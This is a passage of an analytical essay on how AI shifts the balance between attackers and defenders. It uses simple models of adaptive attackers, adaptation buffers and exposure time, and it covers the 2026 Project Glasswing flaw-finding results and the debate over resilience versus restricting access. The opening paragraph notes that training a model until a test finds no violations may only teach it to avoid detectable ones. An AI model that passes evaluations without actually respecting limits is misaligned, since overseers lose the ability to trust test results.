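Repeated testing can even make the results less reliable. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until the test finds no violations, the model may have learned to respect the limits, or it may only have stopped committing the kinds of violation that the test can detect. The test result is the same in both cases. This resembles Brown and Cox's published ranking, except that the estimate can become wrong without anyone reading it, because training itself selects for behavior that passes the test. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of the training process and by deliberately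 blocking the permitted route.

### What still limits adaptation

Bacteria adapt so well because one bacterium's failure does not harm the rest of the population. *Impeding pathways of intrinsic resistance in Escherichia coli confers antibiotic sensitization* reports that bacteria in drug-free liquid grew to about two billion per millilitre, and each of them might have carried a useful mutation. A criminal group can make far fewer attempts, and any of them may get its members arrested.

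Suppose each attempt has a chance q of success and a chance c of getting the attacker caught, and that the attacker can otherwise try again. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

q / (q + c)

An attacker who has a 5% chance of success per attempt and no risk of being caught will succeed eventually. If each attempt also carries a 5% chance of being caught, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 50%. It falls to 20% if the chance of being caught is 20%, and to 9% if that chance is 50%. Detection can therefore stop most adaptive attackers even when it misses most attempts.

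The formula assumes that attackers don't learn from failure, but with good feedback they do, and q rises. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a model based on the observations that attackers tend to return to the kind of target where they last succeeded and avoid the kind where they failed. Hiding the result of an attempt can slow this learning. A hacker often sees at once whether a login worked, while someone who makes a pathogen in secret may have no safe way to find out whether it would spread.

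Brown and Cox's plans A and B show how much such information helps an attacker. Without research, the attacker chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can find out in advance whether each plan will work succeeds whenever at least one of them would, which is 72% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.4). Research therefore makes a successful attack, and the damage it does, more likely. Brown and Cox nonetheless call this the case with the lowest risk to the defender, because the attacker sometimes finds that neither plan will work and gives up.

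Adaptation also takes time and resources. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) simulated attackers who had to develop new tools against a defender that kept switching between computer platforms. Making the platforms as different as possible worked best in short encounters. The outcome depended crucially on how long the attacker needed to develop tools relative to the length of the encounter. If AI cuts that development time from a month to a day, a defence that was adequate for a week-long encounter may no longer be enough.

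Finally, an attacker can switch only if another route exists. Every known route to a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, so controlling those materials blocks them all. An electricity network has many points of attack, and Bier and Gutfraind cite a study in which hardening even a large share of a network did little to reduce the damage from an intelligent attack. They note that protecting many targets at once, as border security does, can work better than hardening them one by one.

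Living things can often adapt by many routes too. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* found that the virus evolved along different genetic paths in Britain and Australia. Kerr and colleagues report that the British and Australian viruses came to cause a similar new disease with almost no mutations in common. Blocking one mutation would probably not have prevented the disease.

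### When adaptivity makes a low threshold worse

Suppose 10,000 people can carry out a cyberattack, but only by running the same published program. A software update that defeats the program stops all of them. Suppose also that each person has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way around the update. There is a 63% chance that at least one will, and if that person shares the method, all 10,000 can attack again. If only ten people could carry out the attack, the chance would be 0.1%. A lower threshold therefore increases both the number of people looking for a way around each defence and the number who can use one that is found.

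AI could make this worse by reducing the skill attackers need to adapt. Attackers who don't understand the program they are running usually can't repair it when it stops working, so defenders have been able to stop them with a simple update. An AI agent that can diagnose the failure and try alternatives would give these attackers some of the persistence of skilled ones. The effect should be strongest for attacks on software, where each attempt takes little time or money, feedback is quick, and a new method is easy to copy.

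The ability to adapt matters much less when every route requires the same scarce input, as with nuclear weapons. It also matters little when attackers have no effective defense to get around, either because nobody has protected the system or because defenders have been slow to respond to a method that still works.

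## Can defences adapt before a capability spreads?

A new AI capability usually appears first in the models of a few companies, and everyone else gets it months or years later. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*. Defenders can use it to prepare, because they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

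Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is the most advanced systems at any given time, which remain expensive to build, so a government can track the few companies involved. A *fixed-capability target* is one level of ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

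She therefore recommends lengthening the buffer instead of trying to stop the spread for ever. Companies can delay open releases, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of giving such help.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

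*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Efforts to manage advanced AI mostly target the first two steps. *Adaptation* means acting on the later steps, with development and spread taken as given.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details or threatening punishment. *Defence* stops the attempt from succeeding, for example by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage after a theft, for example by placing false documents among the real ones in advance. A hospital's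 backup power is also a remedy. It works during an attack on the power grid however the attackers got in, which is useful if they can switch methods.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring the result. A delay at any step delays protection. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

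### How long is the exposure?

Suppose that a capability spreads L months after it first appears at the frontier, and that an adequate defence takes D months from the same date. Society is then exposed for

D − L months

or not at all if D is smaller than L. If a good forecast lets defenders start F months early, the exposure falls to D − L − F.

The table compares three defences under a six-month lag, roughly the recent delay for open-weight models, and under a two-year lag.

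| Defence | D | Exposure if L is 6 months | Exposure if L is 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one known software flaw | 2 weeks | none | none |
| New vaccine | 11 months | 5 months | none |
| Upgrade of half of all buildings, at 2% a year | 25 years | 24.5 years | 23 years |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw. The 11 months run from January 2020, when scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus, to December, when Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine. The building rate is invented.

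A patch protects users only after they install it. About 73 million websites use the web-server software NGINX, according to one estimate in TechRadar's *AI finds 'internet breaker' security flaws in NGINX*. If their owners patched half of the unpatched sites every month, about 1.1 million would still be vulnerable after six months. A general defence against AI hacking also has to deal with thousands of flaws.

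Defenders can look for software flaws during the buffer because the flaws are in the code before anyone attacks, but they can't design a specific vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has seen. For a new pathogen, the 11 months would start with the outbreak, and a longer buffer would not shorten them. Defenders could still use the buffer for the more general preparations that Toner lists, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, factories that can quickly scale up production, and stocks of protective equipment.

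Better ventilation could protect people against many airborne germs at once, but owners renovate buildings slowly. Six extra months before a dangerous capability spreads would hardly change how exposed people are. Work on such a defence has to begin long before the capability exists.

### When dangers arrive faster than defences

Defenders may also face several dangers in a row. Suppose a new danger appears when the invented capability score, which starts at 10, reaches 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each capability spreads after 6 months, each defence takes 12 months to build, and defenders can build only one defence at a time.

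| Growth of the frontier | Months until each danger appears | Months of exposure to each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 points a year | 24, 72, 120, 168 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Exponential, doubling every year | 12, 24, 31, 36 | 6, 6, 11, 18 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60 | 14, 35, then none | 6, 6 |

Under exponential growth, the third danger appears while defenders are still working on the second, so exposure rises even though each defence takes the same time to build.

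Exponential growth in capability doesn't by itself prove that defenders will have less and less time to prepare for each new danger, because nobody knows how real dangers are spaced. If they appeared at 20, 40, 80 and 160 points on a capability scale, exponential growth that doubled the score every year would reach one each year, while linear growth would take longer to reach each successive one.

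A frontier that levels off eventually stops producing new dangers, but the existing ones keep spreading. In the table's last row, the second capability becomes widely available in month 41, six months after the frontier reaches the last danger below its ceiling. Falling prices then bring that capability to still more people. Defenders can use better models than most attackers have while the frontier is rising, but they lose this advantage near a ceiling, as the attackers' models catch up.

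### Who gains when both sides invest more?

AI can speed up the work of attackers and defenders alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both invest more. In their simplest model of software flaws, a system has N undiscovered flaws, of which the attacker finds a and the defender finds d, each at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

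a × (N − d)/N

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 usable ones that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find everything, the attacker has none. More investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they rarely find the same flaws, but later helps the defender, who has missed very few.

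In missile defence, by contrast, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more missiles on both sides to keep favouring the attacker, because a ship probably can't fill the air with enough interceptors to block every path. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with an 80% chance of destroying it, then on average two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100.

Software defenders gain a long-run advantage only if they find nearly all the flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If the attacker finds a of the N flaws, and defenders find d but patch only a share f of those, the attacker has a × (1 − f·d/N) usable flaws. When both sides search equally hard, more searching then helps the attacker until every flaw is found, unless defenders patch more than half of what they find. If both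 sides find all 100 flaws and defenders patch 14% of them, the attacker can use the other 86.

### Defenders who got access first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. After a month, Anthropic reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, including providers of power, water and healthcare. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which is an estimate of L.

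Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. If the two-week average covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, it leaves out the slowest cases.

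In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches "fishy". He criticised Anthropic for withholding details and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's explanation for the low number is plausible. Maintainers normally have 90 days to respond, some publish patches without an advisory, and details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But outsiders can't check the totals. Mozilla's results are some evidence that Mythos is a strong model. With Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because the two searches covered different versions.

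Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Users of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable, publicly available model. How long a defence takes therefore depends on who has to do the work as well as how good the AI is.

OpenAI also restricted access when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers. *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, by Volz and Freedman, reports that the start-up Calif used early access to an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find a critical flaw in Java, which about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Calif warned government agencies in five allied countries and companies such as Google and Microsoft. It announced the discovery on 17 November, the day Oracle released a patch.

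### The web flaws of autumn 2026

The Java flaw was one of several in software that much of the internet uses. On 21 October, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that an OpenAI model had found a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *AI helped find a critical security flaw affecting 70% of the internet* that researchers at three companies had used AI to find and fix a set of such flaws. On 12 November, *Apache Patches Critical HTTP Server RCE Found by Anthropic, Google* (Kovacs, 2026) described a critical flaw in the Apache web server. The NGINX flaws followed within days.

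Headlines about these discoveries can exaggerate how many sites an attacker could enter. TechRadar gives estimates that NGINX runs 15% to 22% of websites, and the two critical flaws affect only servers with a feature called HTTP/2 switched on. NGINX's owner had seen no attacks using the flaws when it released the patches. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* adds that an attack would be hard to carry out. But one of the flaws had been in the software since 2015, and a security engineer quoted in the article says AI can now find such flaws in hours for a few hundred dollars.

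Several teams found that NGINX flaw independently. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's fuller analysis, such overlap favours the defender, because each flaw a defender patches is more likely to be one the attacker would have used. But the overlap also means an attacker with similar tools could have found the flaw first. Even a successful search creates a lot of work. Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX* reports that one of the teams counted 2 new flaws on NGINX's security list in 2025 and 26 so far in 2026. The makers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, delayed a release by three weeks to fit in all the fixes.

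Defenders did worse in another case. In late September, OpenAI's agents found a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library used in many other programs. According to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), a fix had been in Brotli's public code since February, but nobody had realised that it closed a security hole. For about eight months, anyone who compared the old and new code could have found the flaw. After the disclosure, the security company Sweet saw attempted attacks in 88% of the systems it monitors. Sweet sells protection against this flaw, and the attempts may not have succeeded, but the case still shows that a fix can exist for months without protecting most users.

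These cases show that early access helps defenders find serious flaws. Nobody has yet measured how many attacks that access prevented, which would require knowing which flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

### Build resilience, restrict access or slow the frontier?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They think it can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, and that a longer delay would require governments to restrict open-weight models and perhaps research. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could then undo the effort, and a society that had neglected its defences would suffer more. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, which protects against attacks from any source.

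Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such tools have long worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence because defenders know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. They call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". The precedent is imperfect because the older tools mostly find flaws, while an AI model can also carry out much of the attack.

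Supporters of restrictions doubt that defences will be ready in time. Toner describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, guard the parameters of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. Derek Thompson, the journalist Kapoor and Narayanan are replying to, argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not expect. Nobody can prepare early for those, so F would be zero. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several dangers arrived within a few years.

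The example with exponential growth shows how the remedies compare. The table adds a fifth danger at 100 points and changes one thing at a time by a factor of two:

| Change | Months of exposure to each of five dangers |
|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 11, 18, 26 |
| Restrictions double L to 12 months | 0, 0, 5, 12, 20 |
| The frontier doubles every two years instead of every year | 6, 6, 6, 8, 12 |
| Resilience work halves D to 6 months | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3 |

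Restricting access helps immediately but doesn't stop the backlog from growing. Slowing the frontier doesn't help with the first two dangers, but by the fifth it helps more than restriction. Faster defence works best in this example, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan if governments can speed defence up. They acknowledge that governments have done little so far, partly because resilience requires many agencies and organisations to act together, which is harder than restricting a few companies.

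Some defences can't be made twice as fast. AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an opinion piece that favours adaptation over surveillance, cites the private development of Covid-19 vaccines as a success for open societies. Those vaccines took only 11 months to arrive, but more than a million people had died by then. If a pathogen spread faster or killed a larger share of those it infected, 11 months might be far too long, and restricting access to the means of making it would be much more valuable.

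Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews past bans on technologies and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can enforce the rule, and tend to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply and out of sight. Strong demand for AI works against a ban, but training a frontier model needs large, visible facilities, while running a copied one doesn't. A government therefore has a better chance of slowing frontier development than of recalling a capability that has already spread.

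Restrictions would have to hold for only five months beyond the normal lag to allow time for a defence like the vaccine in the first table, but for more than 24 years to cover the upgrade of buildings. None of the bans Sandberg reviews was fully effective. He suggests speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones, as cryptographers are doing with codes that can withstand future quantum computers. A ban needs every developer to comply, but one willing funder can start a protective project even if others mistakenly decline.
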